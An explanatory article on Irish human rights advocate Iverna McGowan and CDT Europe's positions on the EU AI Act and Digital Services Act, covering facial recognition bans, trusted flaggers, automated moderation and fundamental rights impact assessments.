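# Iverna McGowan on Human Rights and the EU AI Act

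## McGowan's career and the making of the AI Act

Iverna McGowan is an Irish human rights advocate who ran CDT Europe from 2020 to 2024. CDT Europe is the Brussels organisation of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group based in Washington. Nearly all of the negotiation of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, took place during those years. CDT Europe lobbied particularly on the Act's treatment of biometric surveillance, its exemptions for police and security services, and the duty to assess a system's effect on people's rights before using it. It also worked on automated content moderation, which falls mostly under a different law.

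CDT Europe's *Europe Office*, an undated web page from McGowan's time as director, sets out the general aims behind this work. The organisation wanted people to be free from unwarranted government surveillance, and it wanted strict independent oversight and checks against bias for any surveillance that did take place. It was also concerned about the discriminatory impact of algorithms. The OECD's *Iverna McGowan*, a biography from the same years, describes her as arguing for international human rights standards to be "at the core of law and policy related to technology".

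### From Amnesty International to CDT Europe

McGowan worked in business before moving into human rights. After a degree in European Studies at Trinity College Dublin and a master's in law at Maastricht, she headed a team at Groupe Open, a French IT services company. She left the private sector in 2009 and then worked at the United Nations and in the human rights unit of the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs.

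McGowan joined Amnesty International's European Institutions Office, which lobbies the EU and the Council of Europe, in March 2012 and became its Director of Programmes in April 2014, according to the European Parliament's short CV, *Iverna McGowan, Acting Director, Amnesty International*. Amnesty International (2016) announced her appointment as head of the office from 1 January 2016 and said she had been acting director for the past year, while the organisation restructured its Europe programme. Amnesty International (2018) announced her departure on 21 September 2018, two days after an interim director had taken over.

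Later biographies are less precise about this period. The OECD profile says McGowan was executive director of the Amnesty office "for seven years", and CPDP's *Iverna McGowan*, a speaker profile from the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference, uses nearly the same words. She worked there for about six and a half years in four successive posts, and was in charge for a little under four of those years, including her year as acting director. The two profiles differ over the Sinti and Roma European Civil Rights Prize of 2016. According to the CPDP profile, McGowan won it for her work on Roma children's access to education. According to the OECD profile, she accepted it on behalf of her team for the office's court cases under the EU's Race Equality Directive. The OECD account is more specific and probably better.

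Two of the priorities that Amnesty International listed for the office in 2016 matter for what came later. One was to combat discrimination, including hate crimes. The other was to ensure that counter-terrorism measures, inside the EU and in its foreign policy, had human rights safeguards. Neither had anything to do with AI at the time. But the dispute over police use of face recognition, five years on, ran along similar lines: how much governments may do in the name of security, and which groups bear the cost when a system makes mistakes. (The rest of the 2016 list dealt with refugees, torture, human rights defenders and the conduct of European companies abroad.)

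After leaving Amnesty, McGowan joined the UN human rights office (the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights). The 2018 announcement did not name her next employer and the biographies give no start date, so her first period there can only be placed between September 2018 and October 2020. As a senior adviser in the European regional office, she led its work on online civic space and on human rights and technology, according to the OECD, and she was also its contact for the rule of law. This is the earliest post in which technology appears as her main subject.

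McGowan moved to CDT in October 2020, according to *What's Next for Human Rights, Privacy and Data Protection in Europe?* (Arts and McGowan, 2021), a broadcast conversation with Petra Arts of the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's page dates the broadcast to May 2021, but the conversation evidently took place in December 2020, since the speakers wish each other a happy Human Rights Day (10 December) and look ahead to the change of US administration on 20 January.

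CDT, its Brussels office and its separate Belgian organisation all predate McGowan, although the CPDP profile states that she "founded and then Directed" the Centre for Democracy and Technology. CDT dates from 1994, according to its *Annual Report 2019* (2020). In August 2012 it advertised for a director to establish an office in Brussels (CDT, 2012), and the post later went to Jens-Henrik Jeppesen, whom the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* describes as CDT's director of European affairs. ECOOM's *Center for Democracy and Technology*, an entry in a Flemish register of organisations, gives 26 February 2019 as the Belgian organisation's date of establishment. McGowan gave the same year in the conversation with Arts, when she described the office as founded under Belgian law "only last year".

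The claim still has some basis. CDT Europe counts 2020 as its first year of full operation, and that December McGowan spoke of "setting up our operations in Europe with a view to growing". It would be fair to say that she built up the office. Its character also seems to have changed. In 2012 CDT had advertised for someone to promote an open and innovative internet and better understanding between the EU and the US on internet policy, and Jeppesen had previously handled government affairs for Dell and Intel. McGowan came from Amnesty and the UN, and the organisation she led put human rights first in its description of itself. It had its own board, took no donations from private companies, and in 2022 was funded by grants from foundations, including the Open Society Foundations, the European AI & Society Fund and the Mozilla Foundation.

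McGowan left in 2024. Asha Allen, previously the deputy director, now heads the organisation, according to *Asha Allen*, a profile from the press freedom project Media Freedom Rapid Response. McGowan returned to the UN human rights office, where the CPDP profile lists her as Tech and Human Rights Advisor. That profile is undated but was online by August 2025. It is the latest record of her post, so she may have moved since.

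### How the AI Act works

The AI Act mostly regulates uses of AI, sorted by the harm they could do. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company ranks people by their behaviour or personal characteristics and treats them worse as a result. High-risk systems are legal if they meet duties on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. A system is usually classed as high-risk because of the field it is used in, such as policing, border control, hiring or credit. Some other systems have only transparency duties; a chatbot, for instance, must make clear that it is a machine. Most software that uses AI falls into none of these categories and has few or no duties under the Act. The large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT have separate rules, which legislators added during the negotiation.

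Under this scheme, police may not use live face recognition in a public square if it is a banned practice, but they may use it with paperwork and supervision if it is high-risk. Much of the lobbying, by both companies and rights groups, was therefore about changing the category of particular uses and deciding who would be exempt.

The two main parties with duties are the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a hospital hires nurses using a software firm's program for ranking job applications, the firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The Commission's first draft and many papers from 2021 and 2022 call the deployer the "user", a term that does not refer to the person affected by the system. Providers have most of the technical obligations, but campaigners paid particular attention to deployers because a provider cannot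 know everything about the setting in which a customer will use its product.

That is the reasoning behind the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which the deployer of a high-risk system works out, before first use, who the system will affect, how it could harm their rights, and what the deployer will do about it. The same face-matching program might raise modest concerns in a search for a missing person and grave ones at a demonstration. A provider assessing the program would have trouble telling these uses apart. The Commission's proposal did not require this assessment. Parliament added the requirement, and negotiators discussed, among other things, how many deployers it should bind.

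The most contested term in the law is remote biometric identification. A biometric system works with measurements of the body, most often the face. Remote identification compares the faces of people at a distance, who may not know it is happening, with a whole database to find out who they are. The term does not cover unlocking a phone with one's face, which compares one cooperating person with one stored template. Remote identification is "real-time" when the comparison happens live, as when a station camera checks passers-by against a watch list, and "post" when an officer runs recorded footage through the system later. Campaigners often speak of "biometric mass surveillance", meaning the use of such data to watch people in public without suspecting anyone in particular. The regulation does not define that phrase, so a demand to ban it can differ a good deal in scope from a legal ban on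 "real-time remote biometric identification".

Content moderation, the removal or demotion of posts by online platforms, falls mainly under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on the duties of platforms. The AI Act came close to overlapping with it. Parliament wanted the AI Act's high-risk list to include recommender systems, the programs that choose what each person sees, on social media platforms with more than 45 million users, but the final law left them out.

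### From proposal to law

Three institutions make most EU laws. The European Commission proposes a text. The Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where national governments sit, each settle their own version. Negotiators from all three then negotiate a single version in closed talks known as trilogues. The AI Act took a little over three years to go through this process.

| Date | Step |
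|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the regulation |
| December 2022 | The Council agrees its negotiating position |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political deal |
| March to May 2024 | Parliament and then the Council adopt the final text |
| August 2024 | The regulation enters into force |

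Only the 2024 texts are law. In June 2023, Parliament voted on a position for talks with the member states, but press coverage made the vote easy to mistake for a final decision. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU ban for AI social-scoring and biometric profiling* (2023) explains that the vote only set a negotiating position, though its headline implies that a ban had passed. Parliament's position was the high point for the rights groups. It included a complete ban on live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces and a stronger right for individuals to complain about AI systems and have decisions explained. Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the law through Parliament, promised after the vote to "fight to protect our position" against the Council. The governments wanted more leeway for their police forces, and the final text is a compromise between the two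 positions.

These dates are needed to interpret any campaign group's statement. In 2021, a group making demands was responding to the Commission's draft. By the autumn of 2023, the same group might have been defending what Parliament had already voted for, and after December 2023 there was almost nothing left to change. McGowan had left Amnesty two and a half years before the proposal appeared, so Amnesty's statements on the AI Act came from the office under her successor, Eve Geddie, and are not evidence of McGowan's views.

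### Signed words, organisational papers and joint statements

Much of the public record associated with McGowan is the work of several people. Signed articles and speeches are the best evidence of what she thought, since she chose the words or at least answered for them, though even there a director speaks for an employer. In the conversation with Arts, she mostly says "we" and presents the positions on surveillance reform and encryption as CDT's, but she sometimes uses "I" to give a personal judgement. The EU's highest court had struck down Privacy Shield, the arrangement for sending personal data across the Atlantic, that July. Asked whether the EU and the US might agree on a new one, she said she was "a little bit wary" because the court had already rejected two such schemes.

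Papers that CDT Europe published in its own name are weaker evidence about McGowan, though often much more detailed about the law, because staff specialists write them and a director normally answers for them without having drafted them. CDT's *Advancing Democratic Values in a Digital World*, a one-page overview from October 2020, lists McGowan as the contact. Its paragraph on AI covers expected benefits in healthcare, energy, transport and the environment and planned work on "responsible uses", but does not call for any bans. This is not enough to conclude that McGowan opposed bans that autumn. She had only just arrived, and the paragraph starts from a 2018 Commission paper, so somebody may well have written it before she came.

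Joint statements are even weaker evidence of any one person's views. Dozens of organisations may sign a single text, and the drafters have to bargain over the wording to win their agreement. CDT Europe's signature means that it found the text acceptable as a whole, but the organisation, and especially its director, may not have cared equally about every demand. Some groups sign mainly to add numbers to a partner's campaign. The number of signatures is useful, though, as a measure of how widely the rights groups in Brussels shared a position.

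The regulation itself provides the least evidence of McGowan's influence. If an article matches something CDT Europe asked for, the organisation may have helped bring it about, but Parliament, other campaigners or a national government may have wanted the same thing for their own reasons. Showing influence would require more direct evidence, such as an amendment that adopts the organisation's wording or a negotiator who credits it.

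## McGowan's own speeches and articles on platforms and automated moderation

McGowan's signed work is mostly about online platforms and the Digital Services Act (DSA). She does not seem to have published an article, interview or testimony of her own on the AI Act, though a minor one may exist. The closest documents are from CDT Europe. In *EU Tech Policy Brief*, Reis and Ceraulo (2023) urged EU leaders to use the AI Act to ban biometric mass surveillance, but McGowan appears in that bulletin only as a contact. CDT Europe's *A Roadmap for Human Rights in Digital Diplomacy* (2023), a talk to diplomats from the member states that December, recommends "clear red lines" on uses of AI such as social scoring and facial recognition. The talk is in the first person, and McGowan may well have given it, since she was director, but the published text does not name the speaker.

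McGowan set out a more general principle in the Arts and McGowan conversation of December 2020, when discussing whether encrypted messaging services should build in a way for the police to read messages. She said that nobody would leave a front-door key at the police station in case someone later committed a crime in the house. Her point was that nobody has yet devised a key that works only in justified cases, so building any such key makes everyone less secure. Campaigners object to live face recognition in public places on similar grounds, because it gives the police a standing power over people nobody suspects of a crime.

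### The 2021 article on civic space

The Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020. On 10 May 2021, McGowan (2021) argued in *European plans to regulate internet will have major impacts on civic space* that the draft could help repressive governments silence their critics. The article appeared on OpenGlobalRights, a website for human rights commentary. "Civic space" means the freedom of people and associations to organise, speak and protest.

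McGowan wrote that Hungary's government wanted people to believe that helping asylum seekers was a crime, and that Poland's wanted them to believe that LGBTI rights were a forbidden "ideology". She asked how a Polish government agency would treat an LGBTI activist's posts if the DSA gave it a say in what stayed online. The draft offered such an agency several ways to get posts removed without going to court. It could become a "trusted flagger", a body whose reports platforms must handle first. Each country would also have a new regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, which McGowan expected to have the power to order removals. Platforms would also have to decide whether a reported post was illegal, so a government could pressure them directly.

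Her answer was that "judicial authorities alone should remain the arbiters of lawful expression". The reasoning starts from EU law, under which a platform is generally not liable for what its users post until it knows that a post is illegal. A well-founded notice can give it that knowledge. If it then leaves the post up, it risks being sued or fined, but if it removes a lawful post, it usually loses very little. A cautious company will therefore remove too much. CDT had already made this argument in its overview of October 2020. In 2023, CDT Europe acknowledged to the diplomats that this position can look "puzzling", since human rights groups normally want companies to be more liable. It explained that a company should answer for harm from its own products, such as the use of personal data to target advertising, but not for its users' speech.

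The article overstated some of the draft's effects. McGowan called a police flagger's notice "tantamount to an order", but a platform may reject a notice, while it cannot simply ignore a binding order. Under the adopted law, the coordinator mainly supervises how platforms run their procedures and does not rule on individual posts in that role, though a member state can give an administrative authority the power to order removals.

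McGowan also liked much of the draft, which would open recommender systems to audit and let users learn why a platform had removed their posts and appeal. She thought disinformation campaigns worked so well because platforms profile people and exploit their prejudices. Better enforcement of data protection law could weaken such campaigns without anyone having to rule on what is true.

In the article, McGowan also feared that governments outside the EU would copy the DSA's removal powers, because many had already copied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. She named Thailand as a country that already criminalised online dissent. Rights groups still have this fear. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, points out in *Ensuring human rights-based, global perspectives in the DSA enforcement* (2026) that countries applying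 to join the EU must adopt the whole DSA, and warns that some provisions leave room for "abusive, politicised enforcement". The warning does not establish that such abuse has happened.

### The speech of 8 November 2022

McGowan (2022) delivered *Opening Remarks* to officials and campaigners at a round table hosted by the UN human rights office, after the EU had adopted the DSA and eight days before it entered into force. She was warmer about the law than she had been in 2021, although the final text still left platforms to judge the notices they received. Her earlier article had mainly argued that only courts should make those decisions. She did not repeat that demand in the speech, but asked how the safeguards would work in practice.

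She welcomed the law's confirmation that governments may not impose "general monitoring". A court can order a platform to take down a particular post, but no authority can oblige it to search everything its users upload for illegal material. The rule dates from an EU directive of 2000. It also limits compulsory automation, since only software could check every post on a large platform, but platforms may still scan voluntarily.

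McGowan also praised the new duty of due diligence "for all fundamental rights". Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess every year how their services could harm people's rights, reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. Because freedom of expression is one of those rights, removing too much content counts as a risk, as does hate speech. The transparency duties she mentioned include giving users reasons for a removal, publishing figures on moderation and, for the largest platforms, giving researchers access to data.

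Her first worry was trusted flaggers. A national coordinator awards this status to bodies with expertise in a kind of illegal content, and platforms must then decide on their notices "without undue delay", according to Radel-Cormann (2026) in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*. The purpose is sensible. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Digital Services Act* contrasts expert reports with the mass of user reports that platforms often cannot act on. But the adopted law lets police forces apply alongside charities and industry bodies, according to Tech Policy Press' *More Questions Than Flags*.

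McGowan asked what would happen if the flagged post came from a whistleblower on police corruption. If an officer posted documents suggesting that colleagues take bribes, and the same police force was a trusted flagger, the force could report the post as an unlawful disclosure of confidential information. The platform would have to prioritise this notice and would have little to go on except the word of a body that the state has recognised as expert, so it might well take the post down. The officer would receive a statement of reasons and could complain to the platform, go to an out-of-court dispute body or sue, but the documents would be offline in the meantime. McGowan doubted how well these dispute procedures would work "at scale and in practice".

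She asked her audience to consider this route together with a second one that the police might have. National law, rather than the DSA, can give the authorities the power to order a platform to act against illegal content or hand over information about a user. The DSA sets conditions for these orders, such as a statement of reasons and information on how to challenge them. In a country with weak courts, though, the police force that the whistleblower accused could get the post removed as a suspected offence and learn who was behind an anonymous account.

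A trusted flagger has priority only within its area of expertise, and the coordinator can suspend one that sends many inaccurate notices. EDRi's *Trusted Flaggers guide for designation* (2023), from a European network of digital rights groups, advised coordinators to go further and refuse police the status altogether, because granting it "effectively turns police authorities into judges". Refusing it would be the surest protection in McGowan's example, but would not affect removal orders.

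The crisis response mechanism was a late addition to the law, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. If extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU, the Commission can require the largest platforms to assess whether their services contribute to the threat and to take measures against it. It can act only on a recommendation from the board of national coordinators. The measures can last up to three months, with a possible three-month extension. McGowan credited campaigners with some of the safeguards but asked how the mechanism would satisfy "legality, necessity and proportionality". Under these standard human rights tests, the law must be clear enough for people to foresee its effects, no milder measure would be enough, and the harm to rights must not outweigh the benefit. The loose definition of a crisis makes the legality test difficult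 to meet.

Finally, she worried that the DSA would be enforced as weakly as the GDPR. She had explained that problem to Arts two years earlier. A company answers mainly to the regulator in the country of its European headquarters, and because so many technology companies chose Ireland, the Irish authority had in effect become Europe's regulator. McGowan questioned whether it had the resources and independence for the job.

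### The case against relying on automated moderation

McGowan doesn't discuss the accuracy of moderation software in either the article or the speech. CDT took a position on it before she arrived, in *Center for Democracy & Technology's Response to the European Commission Consultation*, its June 2020 reply to the Commission's White Paper on AI. Pasquale Esposito, one of the two staff contacts on the reply, said in CDT's *September Newsletter* that he and a colleague had run the Brussels office that year "while waiting for a new Director". McGowan inherited the position and probably agreed with it, but the reply is not evidence of her thinking.

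CDT urged lawmakers not to make filters compulsory and warned that relying on automated tools carries serious risks for free expression. It argued the point only briefly and referred readers to two earlier papers. One such tool, matching software, turns a known illegal image or video into a short code and compares the codes of new uploads with a list of them. It is good at finding copies but cannot identify why somebody posted one, because a terrorist video has the same code on a recruiter's account as in a journalist's report.

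A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, then estimates how likely a new post is to break a rule. Sarcasm and quotation easily mislead it, as can a dialect that was rare in its training examples, so some groups may lose more lawful posts than others. The reply recommended that companies let outsiders test AI systems for such differences. It also recommended regular audits, since no system can be assumed to stay free of bias and error once in use.

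Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when illegal posts are rare. A hypothetical platform might receive 10 million posts a day, of which 10,000 are illegal. A classifier that catches 95% of the illegal posts and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones would flag 9,500 illegal posts and 99,900 lawful ones. If the platform removed everything flagged, about nine in ten removals would be wrong. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer lawful posts but miss more illegal ones.

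An obvious objection is that large platforms cannot do without automation. If a court spent ten minutes on each of a million disputed posts a day, it would need more than 20,000 judges working eight-hour days. Enarsson (2025), in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?*, finds that recent EU laws in effect require a mix of automation and human oversight, because they expect moderation to be both fast and sensitive to context. The need for automation is a serious problem for McGowan's 2021 principle that only courts should decide what is lawful, at least if the principle applies to every removal. It is less of a problem for CDT's reply, which opposed compulsory filters and heavy reliance on software but not all use of it. The DSA similarly lets platforms automate, but they must disclose when they have done so, and qualified staff must supervise decisions on users' complaints.

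The rest of the reply is closer to the later AI Act debate. CDT thought a simple division into high and low risk was too rigid and wanted duties to increase gradually with the risk. It asked for human rights impact assessments with independent review, and said public authorities should not use a system whose serious risks they could not reduce. It also argued that existing European law already ruled out many uses of remote biometric identification in public spaces, and asked the Commission to confirm this in guidance. The mild paragraph on AI in its overview four months later therefore left out much of CDT's position.

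### The worries in light of later evidence

The trusted flagger system has so far looked more weak than overbearing. Deloitte's *Responding to external scrutiny from civil society in the age of AI* counted 71 designated flaggers across 21 member states. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed flaggers and found that accreditation could be cumbersome and that their workload was growing without extra resources. Democracy Reporting International's *From Policy to Practice*, based on focus groups that included eight representatives of national coordinators, reports low confidence in the system. These problems are not the abuse McGowan described, but they could make it more likely, because a police force can absorb unpaid work more easily than a small charity can.

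The Commission consulted on draft guidelines for trusted flaggers between 29 May and 26 June 2026. Agence Europe's *European Commission seeks contributions on draft guidelines on trusted flaggers under DSA* notes that platforms remain responsible for checking whether a reported post is illegal. EFF supported that principle in its response, but warned that poor implementation could lead to over-removal and give government authorities "disproportionate influence over online expression". Campaigners therefore still share McGowan's concern four years on, but they describe it as a risk, and a documented case of a police force flagging its critics would be much stronger evidence.

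The crisis mechanism is harder to judge because the Commission does not appear to have used it by the end of 2025. Politicians can pressure platforms without it. In autumn 2023, amid disputes over posts about the Israel-Hamas war, McGowan's colleague Asha Allen said in a CDT Europe bulletin that public political pressure and a "confused understanding of the DSA" would encourage platforms to restrict lawful speech. In *The Digital Services Act*, a paper for an Irish think tank, Seamus Allen likewise argues that the law may encourage platforms to remove truthful and legal content.

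McGowan's worry about enforcement has the most support. The DSA avoids part of the GDPR's problem by making the Commission the main supervisor of the largest platforms, but national coordinators handle much of the rest. Democracy Reporting International found that many of them relied on informal enforcement because national laws were late, and that they were short of money and staff. The Commission did not impose its first DSA fine until December 2025, when it fined X €120 million. It also faces pressure that McGowan did not mention in 2022. IAPP's *Europe must drastically adapt enforcement strategy against Big Tech*, an opinion piece on a privacy professionals' site, describes White House threats of extra tariffs if the EU keeps fining American technology companies. The older problem in Ireland also remains. On 4 November 2026 the campaigner Johnny Ryan (2026) reported that UN experts had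 contacted the Irish government with concerns about its supervision of the big technology companies.

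## CDT Europe's published positions on biometrics, policing and impact assessments

In June 2023, as the trilogues on the AI Act began, CDT Europe asked the Council for a ban on untargeted facial recognition by police and migration authorities. For targeted police searches, it wanted only a moratorium "until robust safeguards and effective limitations are in place". Ceraulo and Reis (2023), in *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*, set out these demands and compared the Council's and Parliament's texts.

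The credit line for the two staff members reads "Also authored by", which implies a lead author. That may have been McGowan, but neither the June nor the July issue quotes her. Most of the legal reasoning is in CDT Europe's *The Human Rights Risks of Facial Recognition AI Tech in Policing* (2023), an unsigned briefing paper from February.

### Untargeted and targeted facial recognition

Untargeted scanning software checks every face in a video feed against a watch list or other database. In a targeted scan, an officer picks one face, perhaps from a shop's footage of a robbery, and searches a database for that person alone.

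CDT Europe considered this difference more important than the draft law's distinction between live identification and identification from recordings, which it called "arbitrary". The police could film a demonstration, run every face through the software the next day, and get the same list of names a live system would have given them. CDT Europe also saw no good reason for the ban to cover only publicly accessible spaces.

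CDT Europe's February recommendations were narrower than this analysis. They urged members of Parliament to ban untargeted live identification in publicly accessible spaces, which would not have stopped Sunday's search. This was probably tactical, since the draft already banned live use with some exceptions, and Parliament only had to delete them. The June demand was not limited to live use or to publicly accessible spaces.

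CDT Europe asked for a moratorium, which would end once certain conditions were met, rather than a ban, which would last until lawmakers repealed it. It therefore accepted that the police might one day run targeted searches lawfully. It had listed its conditions in February. The police would need a court order for each search, and the judge would have to see good reasons to believe that the person had committed a serious crime listed in the regulation. A match could never be the sole basis for an arrest. The accused would be told of the search and given details such as the photograph the police used, any changes they made to it, and the other matches. Face recognition software often returns several similar faces in order of likeness, so a defence lawyer could ask why the police arrested the fourth person on the list without looking into the first three.

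CDT Europe did not specify who would decide whether the safeguards were good enough. The moratorium could have ended the day the AI Act took effect if the Act had contained them, but it would have worked much like a ban if governments had kept failing to agree on them.

In June 2023, Amnesty International, which McGowan had left almost five years earlier, wanted a broader ban than CDT Europe did. In *EU*, an Amnesty press release from that month, the adviser Mher Hakobyan said there was "no human rights-compliant way to use remote biometric identification" and that no technical or other fix would change this. Hakobyan also wanted the EU to ban the development, sale and export of facial recognition and other mass surveillance technologies, while CDT Europe's demand concerned only their use by the authorities.

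Some of the disagreement is about terminology. CDT Europe classed targeted scans as "non-remote" and asked lawmakers to define "remote" so that a ban on remote identification would apply only to the scanning of crowds. But CDT Europe and Amnesty would apparently still disagree about whether a detective with a court order should be able to search a police database for a robbery suspect's face. CDT Europe thought the danger depended largely on how the police used the technology, so it could accept such a search once its safeguards were in place, but Amnesty thought no safeguard could be enough.

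CDT's approach was still conditional that August. According to Biometric Update's *Rights group says EU biometric surveillance still under debate*, CDT wanted to prohibit mass biometric surveillance but permit other uses, such as at border crossings, under robust regulation.

### The Council's and Parliament's texts

The Council and Parliament disagreed on most of the points about policing that mattered to CDT Europe.

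| Issue | Council | Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public spaces | Ban on police use, with exceptions for victims of crime, certain threats, and suspects | Ban without exceptions |
| Offences that justify live use | The Commission's list, plus others with a maximum sentence of at least five years | None |
| Identification from recordings | High-risk but legal | Ban, except for serious crimes with a judge's prior approval |
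| Border control areas | Not "publicly accessible", so outside the ban | No such exclusion |
| Public database of high-risk systems | Police, migration and border authorities exempt | Public authorities must register the systems they use |
| Systems that have not passed the required assessment | Police may start using one in an emergency without prior authorisation | A court must approve first |

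In their bulletin, Ceraulo and Reis wrote that Parliament would let police search recordings if either a judge had approved the search or it was part of an investigation into a serious crime. Parliament's text was stricter and required both, as Pingen (2023) reported in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*.

The Council presented its changes to live identification as a clarification, and *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (Pingen, 2023) summarizes them as clarifying when such use was "strictly necessary" for law enforcement. CDT Europe wrote in February that the governments wanted to "massively expand" police use. This somewhat overstated the case, because CDT Europe counted threats to life and physical safety as additions when they were already in the Commission's draft. The Council did add threats to health and critical infrastructure, and it removed the requirement that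 the danger be imminent.

CDT Europe had a stronger case about the extra offences. A maximum sentence of five years is a low threshold. Ordinary theft can carry that sentence in Germany, so it could in principle have qualified, although the police would still have had to show strict necessity. Maximum sentences also vary between countries, so the same act might justify scanning a crowd in one country but not another.

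Germany supported the text but said in the Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022) that it needed improvements. Ceraulo and Reis expected Germany to keep pushing for them.

### The case for police exceptions

Supporters of exceptions usually cited terrorist attacks and missing people. Before Parliament's vote, the centre-right European People's Party tried and failed to allow live face recognition in both situations, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*. After the vote, Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, told the BBC that there should be "strict guardrails" on facial recognition, with live use only in specific cases such as terrorism or missing children.

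This argument is strong because the first hours after a child is abducted matter most, and a camera network can search for the child's face at every station at once, which officers cannot do. A law could require the software to delete non-matching faces within seconds, so most passers-by would lose little privacy.

CDT Europe's main answer was that there were so many exceptions that they "effectively swallow the rule". Even a single exception creates a difficulty. A search for one missing child is untargeted in CDT Europe's sense, because the software has to check everyone who walks past. The cameras and software must be in place before the child disappears, so an exception for rare emergencies requires a permanent system, which the police may later want to use for other purposes. McGowan had objected to building police access into encrypted messages for much the same reason.

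False alarms are another problem. If the software wrongly matched one face in a thousand, it would produce about 100 false alerts a day at a station with 100,000 daily passengers. Officers looking for a six-year-old could dismiss most of them at a glance, but if they were looking for adult suspects, each false alert could lead to a stop or an arrest.

CDT Europe's evidence on errors was rather thin. It cited a mistaken arrest at London's Notting Hill Carnival in 2017, and findings that some algorithms were 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and Black people than white men. Algorithms differ widely in quality, so this figure doesn't apply to all of them. CDT Europe also argued that even accurate software would reproduce existing inequalities in policing. It cited a 2021 study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which found that police in some EU countries had stopped almost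 half of the people from certain minorities.

A complete ban would also prevent police from scanning a crowd for an abducted child, a drawback CDT Europe did not discuss in the February paper. A targeted scan can only identify a child whom an officer has already found. Read literally, CDT Europe's safeguards would block even that scan, because a judge would need good reasons to believe that the person had committed a serious crime. A narrow exception for abducted children is therefore much easier to justify than the Council's full list. The December 2023 deal kept exceptions for abduction and trafficking victims, terrorism prevention and suspects of serious crimes, according to Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*.

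### Borders, registration and emergencies

CDT Europe opposed the exclusion of border control areas because many people arriving there are fleeing conflict or persecution and already risk detention and violence. The exclusion mattered mainly for scanning crowds, since the Council's definition of remote identification already left out ordinary passport gates, which compare one traveller with one document. CDT Europe also worried that, away from the border, people without papers might avoid hospitals for fear of being found if authorities linked face recognition to other databases.

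The Council exempted the police from some transparency duties to protect the confidentiality of sensitive operational data. CDT Europe wanted negotiators to reject the exemption from the public database. Without an entry there, someone the software has misidentified may never learn that the police use it. An entry could describe the system's type and purpose without revealing which cameras it is connected to, so secrecy seems a weak reason for a complete waiver.

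Ceraulo and Reis also noted that the Council's changes would let police use unassessed systems in emergencies without a judge's approval. The Council's text did require police to seek authorisation from the supervising authority during or after the use, and to stop if it refused. The bulletin contains no separate demand on this point. In a May 2024 explainer by Laura Lazaro Cabrera, CDT Europe (2024) still expressed "numerous concerns about privacy and surveillance" in the adopted law.

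### The impact assessment that Parliament proposed

CDT Europe had long criticised the AI Act for starting from categories of risk instead of people's rights. In the July 2023 bulletin, Ceraulo and Reis called fundamental rights impact assessments an important element of the law because they would make companies and public bodies more accountable. The Council's position did not require these assessments, although the Council showed some willingness to accept a version of them in technical meetings that summer.

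Lawrence-Archer (2023), in *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act*, reproduced the full text of Parliament's proposal, Article 29a. Suppose that a city wants to use a high-risk program to choose which welfare claims to check for fraud. It would have to go through roughly these steps:

1. Before the first use, it describes what the program is for, where and for how long it will run, and which groups it is likely to affect, such as single parents on benefits.
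2. It checks that the use is lawful. It then works out the foreseeable effects on people's rights and on the environment, including specific risks to marginalised or vulnerable groups.
3. It notifies the national supervisory authority and, as far as possible, involves representatives of the people affected, including equality and data protection bodies. They have six weeks to respond.
4. It writes a detailed plan for reducing the harms and sets up human oversight, complaint handling and redress.
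5. If it cannot produce such a plan, it must not use the program, and it has to inform the provider and the authority.
6. It publishes a summary of the results.

The city would need a new assessment if the circumstances changed. Small and medium-sized firms could skip the consultation. Among private companies, only the "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that the EU's Digital Markets Act regulates, would have to publish a summary. Systems for managing critical infrastructure were exempt from all of these requirements.

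This was more than paperwork because the city had a duty not to use a program without a plan. Still, the city would be the first to judge its own plan, and if it had already paid for the software, it would have a reason to find the plan adequate.

### Whether data protection assessments already suffice

Opponents called the new assessment redundant because the GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation's planned use of personal data is likely to put people's "rights and freedoms" at high risk. Avaaz's *4 myths busted about Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIAs) for AI* discloses that the campaign group, which supported Parliament's proposal, commissioned Lawrence-Archer's legal opinion from the agency AWO. The opinion is not neutral, but readers can check its reasoning.

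Lawrence-Archer's best argument is that the GDPR applies only to personal data. A border agency might predict where unseaworthy migrant boats will appear, using only the routes of earlier boats. If it sets the system to tolerate too many misses, it may send no patrol to a boat in distress, and people may drown. The agency would not have to do a data protection assessment, because it has processed no personal data. Parliament had added systems that forecast border crossings to the high-risk list, so the assessment it proposed would probably have applied.

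Two of the other examples, a navigation app that sends drivers through quiet streets and a railway that raises fares at busy times, are less convincing. Neither seems to fall under Article 29a, so Parliament's assessment would not have covered them either.

Lawrence-Archer argued that even where personal data is involved, data protection assessments tend to concentrate on privacy and security. The French regulator's guidance gives the example of an employee bribed by a competitor, and the Irish regulator's examples of risks do not mention algorithmic discrimination. This evidence is indirect because organisations rarely publish their assessments, and Lawrence-Archer acknowledged that it was inconclusive. The GDPR's wording is broad enough that assessments could cover discrimination if organisations and regulators took it seriously.

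The consequences of a bad result also differ. Under the GDPR, an organisation that cannot reduce a high risk must consult the regulator, which has to intervene if it wants to stop the project. Article 29a would have required the deployer itself to refrain from using the system.

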